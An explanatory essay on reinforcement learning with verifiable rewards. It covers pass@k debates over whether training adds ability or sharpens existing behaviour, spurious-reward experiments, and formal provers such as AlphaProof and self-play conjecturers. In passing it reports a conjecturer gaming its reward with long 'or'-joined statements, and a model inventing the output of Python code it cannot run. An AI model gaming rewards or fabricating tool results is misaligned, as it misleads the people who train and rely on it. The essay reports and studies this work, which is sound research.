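More elaborate methods don't necessarily help. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) compares four methods on a task that the base model never solved. Two of them estimate the value of each intermediate step by completing the solution from that point many times. Those completions failed too, so the estimates carried no information, and both methods still solved nothing after about five times as much training as the others. On an easier version, which the base model solved about 20 per cent of the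 time, all four methods learned the task.

For a group of 16 answers, the chance of getting at least one right and one wrong is

1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

where p is the model's success rate on the problem.

| Success rate | Groups with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | More than 99.9% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 15% |

When a model's success rate on a problem is 0.1 per cent, more than 98 per cent of the computation used to generate answers is wasted. The same is true at 99.9 per cent, when the model has almost nothing left to learn from the problem.

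A language model with random weights would be far below the top row. If it chose each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, its chance of producing a particular five-token answer would be 1 in 10²⁵, and R1-Zero's entire run included only 5.3 million answers. Two incompetent attempts at a mathematics problem are usually both wrong, but when two incompetent players play Go, one of them still wins. AlphaGo Zero could therefore start from random weights and get a useful result from its first game.

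Pretraining on human text therefore made R1-Zero's first successes possible, as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero without any human games. R1-Zero's problems, answer keys and test cases also came from outside the model, but they are tiny compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text.

Some pretrained models are too weak to improve this way. Zelikman and colleagues could not get GPT-2 to do so even on addition. In DeepSeek's early experiments, a 7-billion-weight model and a 16-billion-weight model did not improve meaningfully on AIME, and they began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The team succeeded with models of 32 billion weights and more, and concluded that the size of the base model is very important.

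Size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-Math-7B later improved with only 7 billion weights. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* reports clear gains for a model with 0.8 billion weights that learned to answer questions with a search tool. What the model learned in pretraining and how hard the task is for it probably matter as much as size.

### Keeping problems within reach

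The simplest remedy is to choose problems that the model solves some of the time. Singh and colleagues sorted the MATH questions by the base model's success rate and found the largest gains on those it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. But as the model improves, some problems become too easy. Some developers therefore discard groups in which every answer has the same reward and sample again, as in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026). This keeps groups with no training signal from diluting the update, but the model has already used computation to generate them. Resampling also can't help if the model fails at every problem in the set.

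For those cases, developers can give credit for partial success. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes training a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on programming problems it almost never solved. Training failed when a program had to pass every test to earn a reward, so the researchers rewarded the proportion of tests passed instead. By the end of this stage, fewer than 1 per cent of programs passed all the tests, but that was enough for the researchers to switch back to the all-or-nothing reward. The model then found complete solutions and learned to produce them consistently.

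Partial credit requires a task with parts that a program can check separately. A long mathematical solution with one final number doesn't have such parts unless somebody supplies intermediate answers. Another option is to start with easier problems. In the STaR experiment without hints, the model learned addition in this order by itself, doing poorly on sums of a given length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. Mid-training can also get the model to its first successes.

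### How far developers rely on it in 2026

R1 spread the method quickly. In the Scientific American article *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a researcher said the model had been "quite influential" among AI researchers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers often use verifiable rewards to fine-tune language models.

Judging by Amodei's interviews in February 2026, Anthropic treats the method as a central part of training, but he did not separate its contribution to Claude's abilities from that of pretraining or human examples.

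DeepSeek did not use large-scale reinforcement learning extensively for software engineering when training R1, because running the tests takes so long that it slows training. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real faults in software, R1 solved 49.2 per cent of the tasks, compared with 42.0 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. For tasks without a reliable verifier, such as writing, the team relied on human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

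## Whether such training adds ability or brings out what was there

The AIME scores showing R1-Zero's improvement count only one attempt per problem. A base model that fails on its first attempt might succeed on its fiftieth, so training may only have made correct answers more frequent. Researchers test for this by giving the trained model and its base model many attempts at each problem.

### Success over many attempts

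Their usual measure, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 1 per cent, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92 per cent.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate

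pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. With one correct answer out of 10 and k = 5, it is 126/252, so pass@5 is 50 per cent. Putting p = 0.1 into the simpler formula would give 41 per cent, and that shortcut comes out too low on average.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, so one model can lead at small k and another at large k. Suppose a base model solves each problem in a set on 2 per cent of attempts. After training, it solves 70 per cent of the problems on 60 per cent of attempts, and never solves the rest. The trained model leads at small k, but the base model leads at large k.

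| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 42% |
| 10 | 18% | 70% |
| 60 | 70% | 70% |
| 256 | 99% | 70% |

### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. The paper compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) to versions of them trained on verifiable rewards. On six sets of mathematics problems, the trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. The largest k was 128 on most sets and 1,024 on AIME 2024. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Programming tasks and problems with images gave similar results.

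In a closer study, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
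| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After step 150, pass@1 rose by another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones. Much of the later gain was therefore specific to the training problems. Over the whole run, pass@256 on new problems fell by about 5 points, or about 43 problems.

On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Among about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had not, and failed four that the base model had solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit on what the trained model can do. They found that distillation could exceed this limit. A small Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions still solved clearly more problems than its base model as the number of attempts per problem increased.

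Their own results also show that pass@1 can rise a lot without much loss at pass@256. Reinforce++, one of the six training algorithms they compared, raised pass@1 on the new problems from 10.2 to 28.0 per cent, while pass@256 went from 69.1 to 69.7 per cent. The rise at pass@256 is too small to establish new ability. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain at pass@1 comes with a loss at pass@k. If that holds here, the loss was either too small to measure or appears only beyond 256 attempts.

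### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, offer a theory of how a model could improve by training on its own output without outside feedback. They accept that this can't create information the model doesn't have. But a model can often recognise a good answer more easily than it can produce one, so training can make the answers it rates highly more probable, which they call *sharpening*.

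In their main version, the model rates a complete answer by the probability it assigns to that answer. The best-rated answer can still be hard to find. Suppose a model starts with word A 60 per cent of the time and then splits evenly between two endings, so each of those answers has a probability of 30 per cent. The other 40 per cent of the time it starts with B and always finishes the same way, so that answer has a probability of 40 per cent. Choosing the most likely word at each step leads to A and misses the most likely complete answer, which starts with B.

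Huang and colleagues tested this by sampling 50 answers per question and fine-tuning models on the most probable one, with no answer key. On MATH, this raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19 per cent relative to choosing the most likely token at each step. On GSM8K, the gain was under 2 per cent. Selecting by probability sometimes made results worse, because short answers tend to be more probable even when a problem needs long reasoning.

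The number of samples that sharpening needs depends on the model's *coverage*, which Huang and colleagues measure as the average of

1 / (the base model's probability for its best-rated answer)

If that probability is 1 per cent on every question, the average is 100. If it is one in a billion, the average is a billion and sampling is impractical. They prove that any method that relies on sampling from the base model needs, in the worst case, a number of samples proportional to this average. A method that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes avoid this requirement, because what it learns from one answer carries over to related ones. Their clearest example uses a much simpler kind of model than a transformer.

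Sharpening also describes training with an answer key, which replaces the model's own rating with a reward of 1 or 0. If training also penalises movement away from the base model with strength β, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

With β = 0.1, this multiplies the weight of every correct answer by about 22,000. If the base model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, the trained model solves it 99.6 per cent of the time. But if the base model's chance is one in ten billion, training raises it to only about two in a million.

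In this ideal case, the chance of success never falls on any problem, so pass@k can't fall either. Sharpening therefore explains why a base model catches up with the trained model, but not why it overtakes it. Real training samples only a few answers per problem, and an update that makes one solution more likely can make others less likely.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a growing number of others stopped being solvable, which offset the gain. Limiting updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks, while updates from easier problems tended to lower it. Under the group-relative formula that DeepSeek used, eight failures would produce no update,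 so this result must depend on a different scoring rule or on sorting the problems by earlier attempts.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tests a method that protects a model's ability to solve problems the base model solves only occasionally. Most of the method's advantage came from not losing this ability. The paper states that going beyond what the base model can already reach still requires something else, such as distillation, search, tools or a graded sequence of problems.

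### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If training mainly brings out existing behaviour, it might work even when the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Before training, it solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
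|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, half the time | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Much of the gain came from a habit the model already had. In 65 per cent of its answers, it wrote Python code and then made up the output, because it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90 per cent. Shao and colleagues got a gain of 15 points without any training by making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

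Code is only part of the explanation. When they also withheld rewards from answers containing Python, rewarding boxed answers no longer helped, but rewarding wrong answers still produced the same gain on MATH-500. In the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, answers with code were less accurate than those without, and the rewards that improved the model did so mostly by making it use code less.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to the clipping rule in the group-relative method. Random rewards should otherwise cancel out, since they make a good answer less probable as often as more probable. If the rule caps increases at a factor of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the cap at 0.012. A token at 0.9 would reach it at 1.08, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so the rule never stops that token's probability from rising. It does stop the probability from falling far,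 and over many updates this favours whatever the model already tends to do. Runs with clipping turned off did not reliably improve.

Others dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes evidence that the model had memorised the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark that the model couldn't have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Another group calculates that the clipping effect is too small to matter and reports gains from random rewards on models outside the Qwen family. According to the review, the question is open.

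*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the effect of random rewards also depends on the prompt. An OLMo 2 model trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens gave sharply different results depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the strings. The instruction can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

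These results weaken many earlier claims, because Qwen models were the standard choice for this research. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods, one that rewards agreement with the model's most common answer and one that trains on a single problem. Both worked well on Qwen models but often did nothing for Llama or OLMo. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared several papers' results with those of the same models given better prompts. They argue that training should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt. DeepSeek's test on Qwen2-Math-7B also deserves some caution, because it used an earlier Qwen model and a contest older than that model.

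But correct rewards help more than random ones. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the others changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also used less code later in training as its reasoning in ordinary language improved. In a 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues write that the large gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements", which does not rule out real gains from informative rewards.

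### Discounting lucky guesses

More attempts also mean more lucky guesses. A program that guessed blindly among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would hit the right one within 1,024 tries with a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or 64 per cent. On average, it would be credited with solving about 19 of the 30 problems.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that the models solved less than 5 per cent of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had produced at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems whose answers the model could guess without reasoning. Of the six remaining hard problems that they could judge, the base model had a properly reasoned solution to five and the trained model to four.

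In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used another language model to check far more solutions. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on verifiable rewards. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

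They also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, β the chance that faulty reasoning does, and q the share of attempts with correct reasoning. In a large group of attempts, the average advantages are

correct reasoning: (1 − q)(α − β)/σ

faulty reasoning: −q(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α = 0.9, β = 0.2 and q = 0.3, these come to about 1.0 and −0.43, so training favours correct reasoning. If a particular mistake usually happens to give the right answer, β can exceed α, and then training reinforces the mistake.

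This reply has limits. The trained model had little or no advantage on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, which the base model could already solve with sound reasoning in a few attempts, and none on Minerva. The judge was an 8-billion-weight model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it may rate reasoning in that style more highly, though Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution and checked some difficult cases by hand. Yue and colleagues also saw the base models catch up on programming problems, and lucky guesses can't explain that, because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

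### Longer training on varied tasks

Another reply is that the runs were too short and too narrow. In the 2025 ProRL project, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained for longer and on a wider range of tasks. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, they argue that prolonged training extends what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model. Wen and colleagues report that Liu's team detected new patterns of reasoning but acknowledged some loss at pass@k. Wen and colleagues also cite the team behind the AceReason-Nemotron model, who found statistically significant gains at up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting lead on recent programming problems.

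Longer training alone is unlikely to be the explanation, because pass@256 fell steadily over the 450 steps that Yue and colleagues tracked. That run used only competition mathematics, so it doesn't test whether training on more varied problems helps.

### Learning to combine skills

Sharpening can have large effects on problems with many steps. Suppose a solution has 50 steps, each of which succeeds independently, and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time solves the problem about once in 56 million attempts (0.7⁵⁰). If training raises this to 95 per cent, the model succeeds about once in 13. Its pass@256 rises from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent, although it has learned no new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this multiplication of probabilities to explain how training on problems a model can solve can help it solve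 ones it previously could not.

The benchmarks that Yue and colleagues used leave less room for such an effect. On MATH500, for example, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 96.2 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts, so the trained model could solve at most 19 more.

Artificial tasks let researchers control which skills appear in training. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 5 and 7 can reach 22 with 3 × 5 + 7. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and build expressions with structures that were not in training. Some lopsided structures remained difficult, even when they were no deeper than others the model had mastered.

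Practice on separate skills doesn't reliably teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69 per cent on two mathematical skills after training on both, but failed in almost all cases on problems that required combining them. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

Training on combined problems works better than training on separate ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems in pairs for training and then tested models on chains of three. A 4-billion-weight model scored 69.4 per cent after training on the pairs and 40.3 per cent after training on the separate problems. For a 30-billion-weight model, the scores were 78.4 and 58.5 per cent. The models trained on separate problems already solved many of the chains, so the gains are stronger evidence that paired training improved reliability than that it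 added a missing ability.

Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills from scratch. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026), by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, found that it can teach a model to combine simple skills the model already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) got a different result with chains of algebra problems. If the model had first trained on worked examples of two-part chains, reinforcement learning improved it substantially on chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, it didn't improve at all, although it could solve each part separately. One possible reason is that it never completed a whole chain and so never earned a reward. A few worked examples would then have supplied the small amount of outside information it needed.

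### How many attempts should count?

The untrained AlphaGo Zero gives every legal move some probability. A player picking at random from 362 moves has about a 1 in 10²⁵⁶ chance of making a particular series of 100 moves. But with unlimited attempts, that player would eventually play every possible winning game, and by that standard AlphaGo Zero's training added no ability. Any claim about what a model "can" do therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts.

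Yue and colleagues recognise this and note that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. But they argue that language models need only 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. They also suggest that training takes Go programs further than language models because of pretraining. A language model needs pretraining to earn its first rewards, but pretraining also keeps its attempts close to what it already does, since most departures from that produce nonsense and earn nothing.

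The right limit on attempts depends on how the model is used. A programmer with a good set of tests can run a base model 256 times and keep a program that passes, though this takes about 256 times the computation of a single run. Someone asking for medical advice has no such test, so one correct answer among 255 wrong ones is useless if nobody can tell which it is. For that person, a model whose first answer is correct 60 per cent of the time, up from 1 per cent, has in practice gained an ability.

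Training can reinforce only solutions common enough to turn up in the number of attempts per problem that the developer can pay for, which was 16 for R1-Zero. But each update changes which solutions are common. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play through a long series of such changes, and a limit measured before training wouldn't have predicted its final ability.

Yue and colleagues can still claim that, on standard benchmarks and with up to about a thousand attempts per problem, base models solve nearly everything their trained versions do, and sometimes more. Critics can reply that this does not always hold, since training has made some problems solvable that the base model had failed hundreds of times, especially problems whose solutions have many steps. Neither side's evidence settles the question for the largest systems, because the models that Yue, Wen and their colleagues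 compared had at most 32 billion weights, while the base model behind R1-Zero has about 20 times as many.

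## Proofs checked by a computer: AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without mathematical proofs, which an answer key can't check. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof, so it can determine whether a proof is correct, much as the rules of Go determine who won a game.

### What a proof checker does

To prove a theorem in Lean, a user first writes the theorem as code, then applies *tactics*, small programs that each change what is left to prove. Suppose the theorem is that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". One tactic assumes "P and Q", which leaves the goal "Q and P". Another splits that goal into "Q" and "P", which both follow from the assumption. The tactics build a record of the complete argument, and a small part of Lean called the *kernel* checks it. The kernel rejects an invalid record no matter what produced it, so errors in a tactic can't get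 a false theorem accepted.

The kernel needs very little outside information to check a proof. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) allowed proofs to use only three axioms besides the kernel's rules of logic. One of these allows a proof to pick an item from any non-empty collection. Kernels can have bugs like any other software, but programmers have written versions in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

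Lean does for a proof-searching program what the simulator did for AlphaGo Zero. After every tactic, it computes exactly what is left to prove, and at the end it determines exactly whether the proof is valid. Checking a proof usually takes far less computation than finding one.

Mathematics is still harder to learn this way than Go. When a search for a proof fails, the statement may be false or the search may have been too short, and there is no opponent to keep the task at the right difficulty. Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but a prover needs statements to work on, and the axioms don't determine which ones are worth proving.

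### AlphaGeometry: theorems from random diagrams

One solution is to generate statements at random. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this for AlphaGeometry in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. AlphaGeometry solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. It uses a specialised geometry language instead of Lean, and it learned without human proofs or problems.

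The hard part of such problems is often finding an *auxiliary construction*, a point or line that the problem doesn't mention but the proof needs. For example, to prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, it helps to add D, the midpoint of BC. Existing programs could quickly deduce consequences from a diagram, but they relied on hand-written rules of thumb to add anything to it. Trinh and colleagues produced examples of good constructions in four steps.

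1. A program builds a random diagram one object at a time. It might draw a triangle with AB = AC and then mark D, the midpoint of BC.
2. A deduction engine applies rules of geometry and algebra until it finds no new facts. Here it finds that triangles ABD and ACD have equal sides, and so that the angles at B and C are equal.
3. For each fact, the program traces back through the deductions to find a small set of premises that the fact depends on.
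4. The program keeps the premises needed to state the fact as the problem, and moves the others into the proof. Nobody needs D to state that the angles at B and C are equal, so marking D becomes the first step of the proof.

D was in the diagram before the engine started looking for facts, so the program needs no insight to add it. A model that trains on the result has to learn to propose D when given only the triangle.

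Trinh and colleagues ran this process on 100,000 parallel workers for 72 hours, using nearly a billion random sets of premises. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which included an auxiliary construction. They trained a small language model with 151 million weights, first on all the proofs and then on those 9 million. The deduction engine runs first on each new problem. If it doesn't find a proof, the model suggests a construction and the engine runs again.

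The test consisted of 30 IMO problems from 2000 onwards.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing complete proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method, the previous best | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's deduction engine alone | 14 |
| The engine with constructions suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| The engine with human rules of thumb for constructions | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The model's constructions account for 11 of the 25 solved problems. Human engineering accounts for much of the rest, since adding algebra to an older deduction engine had raised its score from 7 to 14. More training data helped, but with diminishing returns, as a model trained on a fifth of the data still solved 21 problems.

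People also supplied the deduction rules and the list of constructions for drawing diagrams, which includes ideas such as the centroid of a triangle. Trinh and colleagues attribute the program's rediscovery of some well-known theorems to those ideas. None of the 30 test problems appeared in the synthetic data.

AlphaGeometry is good evidence that synthetic data can take a system beyond the program that generated the data. But that program doesn't use the model, so a better model would not produce better data, and the result is no evidence that the process can repeat. The method also requires an engine that can work out nearly everything that follows from a random set of premises. Trinh and colleagues expect such an engine to be difficult to build in other fields, such as combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

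### AlphaProof: a million problems in translation

For AlphaProof, Google DeepMind used problems that people had already written. Hubert and colleagues first had to translate them into Lean, because mathematicians had formalised only a tiny fraction of the mathematics written in ordinary language. For the translation, they fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of Google's language models, on about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand.

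They then improved the translator with a loop similar to STaR. The model translated problems that already had an expert translation, and an early version of AlphaProof tried to prove the two translations equivalent. When it succeeded, they added the model's translation to the training set, which grew to about 70,000 examples. The final translator turned about a million problems into 80 million Lean statements, about 80 per problem.

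Many of those versions were wrong. On a test of 50 IMO problems, the translator got 60 per cent right at the first attempt. AlphaProof can still train on a wrong translation, because it is a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion weights. It was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then trained to imitate 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. As with R1-Zero, human material made the first successes possible.

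The search works much like AlphaGo Zero's, with tactics in place of moves. The network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. The main change is that when a tactic splits a goal into parts, the search gives priority to the part that looks hardest, because a proof has to settle every part. If one part needs three more steps and another needs seven, the position has a value of −7.

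During training, a scheduling program picks a statement and decides at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove it. The program favours new statements and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time, which makes up for the lack of an opponent. The network trains on the proofs and disproofs it finds, mixed with 10 per cent Mathlib material, and learns nothing from failed attempts.

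The main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days, where a TPU-day is one of Google's chips running for a day. Translating the problems to produce the practice material took more computing, about 100,000 TPU-days.

AlphaProof's results bear on whether training adds ability. The final network solved about 30 per cent of historical IMO problems using only 300 search simulations. Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions did not reach that level even with vastly more search, at least within the amounts they tried. By contrast, the base models that Yue and colleagues tested caught up with their trained versions when they had enough attempts.

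### Extra training on a single problem

When search fails on a hard problem, AlphaProof can keep training. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original until it proves the original or runs out of time. Hubert and colleagues guided Gemini with 791 examples of problems paired with useful variants.

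The table gives results on 258 past IMO problems, excluding geometry, and on 189 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Average computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Extra training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Extra training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

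The gains continued, but the last row uses 360,000 times as much computation as the first. Its total across all 258 IMO problems is about 129,000 TPU-days, more than the main training run used.

DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 IMO problems, using a version it had frozen before their release. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand. Some asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini produced 500 candidate answers for each, and AlphaProof disproved as many of the wrong ones as it could. It eliminated 99 per cent of them for the first problem but only 7 per cent for the sixth.

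AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem. One of these was Problem 6, which only five contestants solved. Each took AlphaProof two to three days of extra training, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours for all six problems. AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem. A newer version of AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

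### Minimo: starting from the axioms

AlphaProof learned from its own proofs, but people wrote nearly all the problems. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, built a system called Minimo that uses no problems written by people. It starts with a language model with random weights and the axioms of one area of mathematics, and the model invents its own conjectures.

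A model with random weights would produce gibberish, so a program restricts each token to those that can continue a well-formed statement. A tree search guided by the same model then looks for a proof. Minimo measures a theorem's difficulty by the probability the model assigned to the steps of its proof. It labels the tenth of theorems with the least likely proofs "hard" and trains the model to write hard conjectures on request.

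At first the model can prove only 10 to 20 per cent of its conjectures, so Poesia and colleagues also train it on failed searches. For example, if the model conjectures that 2 + 1 = 0, the search can't prove it but may derive 2 + 1 = 3 along the way. Minimo then treats 2 + 1 = 3 as the original goal and trains on its derivation as a successful proof. A failed search can yield hundreds of new true statements. Without this technique, the model ended up proposing only easy conjectures.

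Poesia and colleagues ran five rounds of 200 conjectures each in logic, arithmetic and group theory. In group theory, the average length of a conjecture's proof grew from 2.67 steps to 5. The models also got better at proving theorems they had never trained on, 35 from a logic textbook and 10 from a game that teaches Lean. They proved four of the logic theorems only after the last round.

So a model can start from axioms alone and improve at mathematics that people care about, but these were very simple theorems, and the gains were shrinking by the final rounds. The conjectures also became longer without becoming deeper. In group theory, where e is the element that leaves others unchanged, the one with the longest proof was

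if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²)))

which no mathematician would bother to state. Poesia and colleagues trace this to a missing ability. Minimo can't reuse a theorem it has proved, so every proof starts again from the axioms, and the easiest way to make a statement harder is to make it more complicated.

### Self-play between a conjecturer and a prover

Later systems combined invented conjectures with pretrained models. In STP, which Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma introduced in 2025, one language model acts as both conjecturer and prover. According to *Bourbaki* (2025), the conjecturer proposes statements just beyond the prover's current ability, and the prover works on these and existing problems. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to narrow to a few topics even when the starting statements are varied.

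Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, a group that includes Dong and Ma, ran such a loop for much longer to find out why it stalls. They used DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-weight model already trained for Lean, and a fixed set of 3,323 problems. For each unsolved problem, the conjecturer writes a simpler related one, and the prover attempts it eight times. If a share s of those attempts succeeds, the conjecturer's reward is

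(1 − s) × guide score

The reward is zero if no attempt succeeds or if the conjecture is among the easiest 30 per cent. The guide, another copy of the model, scores how relevant and how clearly stated the conjecture is. A clear, relevant conjecture that the prover solves in two of eight attempts might receive a reward of 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68.

Without the guide, the conjecturer earned rewards for conjectures that weren't useful. It wrote long statements that joined many claims with "or". By late in the run, more than 80 per cent of its conjectures had this form, compared with under 10 per cent of the original problems. The conjectures were suitably difficult and Lean verified the proofs, so the prover had more training data than before. But a proof checker guarantees only that data is correct, not that it is useful for training, and the prover solved fewer of the target problems.

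The guide raised the share of problems that the system would eventually solve from 65.5 to 67.1 per cent, according to curves fitted to the results. That gain is small, since the fits varied by 1.1 per cent. The gain over ordinary reinforcement learning was about 7 per cent. A frozen conjecturer, like the one AlphaProof uses for its variants, did worse than one that kept learning, because the prover soon learned to solve everything the frozen one produced.

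Bailey and colleagues also report that their small model eventually solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. But the large model had four attempts at each problem, while the small one had by then made 6.3 million attempts, including those on conjectures, or about 1,900 per target problem. The small model had also trained on the problems used in the comparison. The loop also depended on the researchers, who repeatedly revised the guide's instructions after reading the conjectures and trained the guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini.

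*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) studies such loops mathematically. It links two theorems only if every prover considered has success rates on them that differ by at most ε. If ε is 0.1, a theorem that a prover always proves is at least ten links away from one that it never proves, and the conjecturer has to supply the theorems in between. The paper's first result assumes that there are infinitely many theorems and that they are well enough connected. It doesn't show that real mathematics has a path of such links to every theorem worth proving.

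### Formal proving in late 2026

A free model can now solve most of the contest problems that AlphaProof struggled with. The French company Mistral released the model, Leanstral 1.5, in July 2026. It solved 587 of 672 Putnam problems, according to Mistral's own figures, reported in The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks*. It scored only 34 per cent on FATE-X, a test of doctoral-level algebra.

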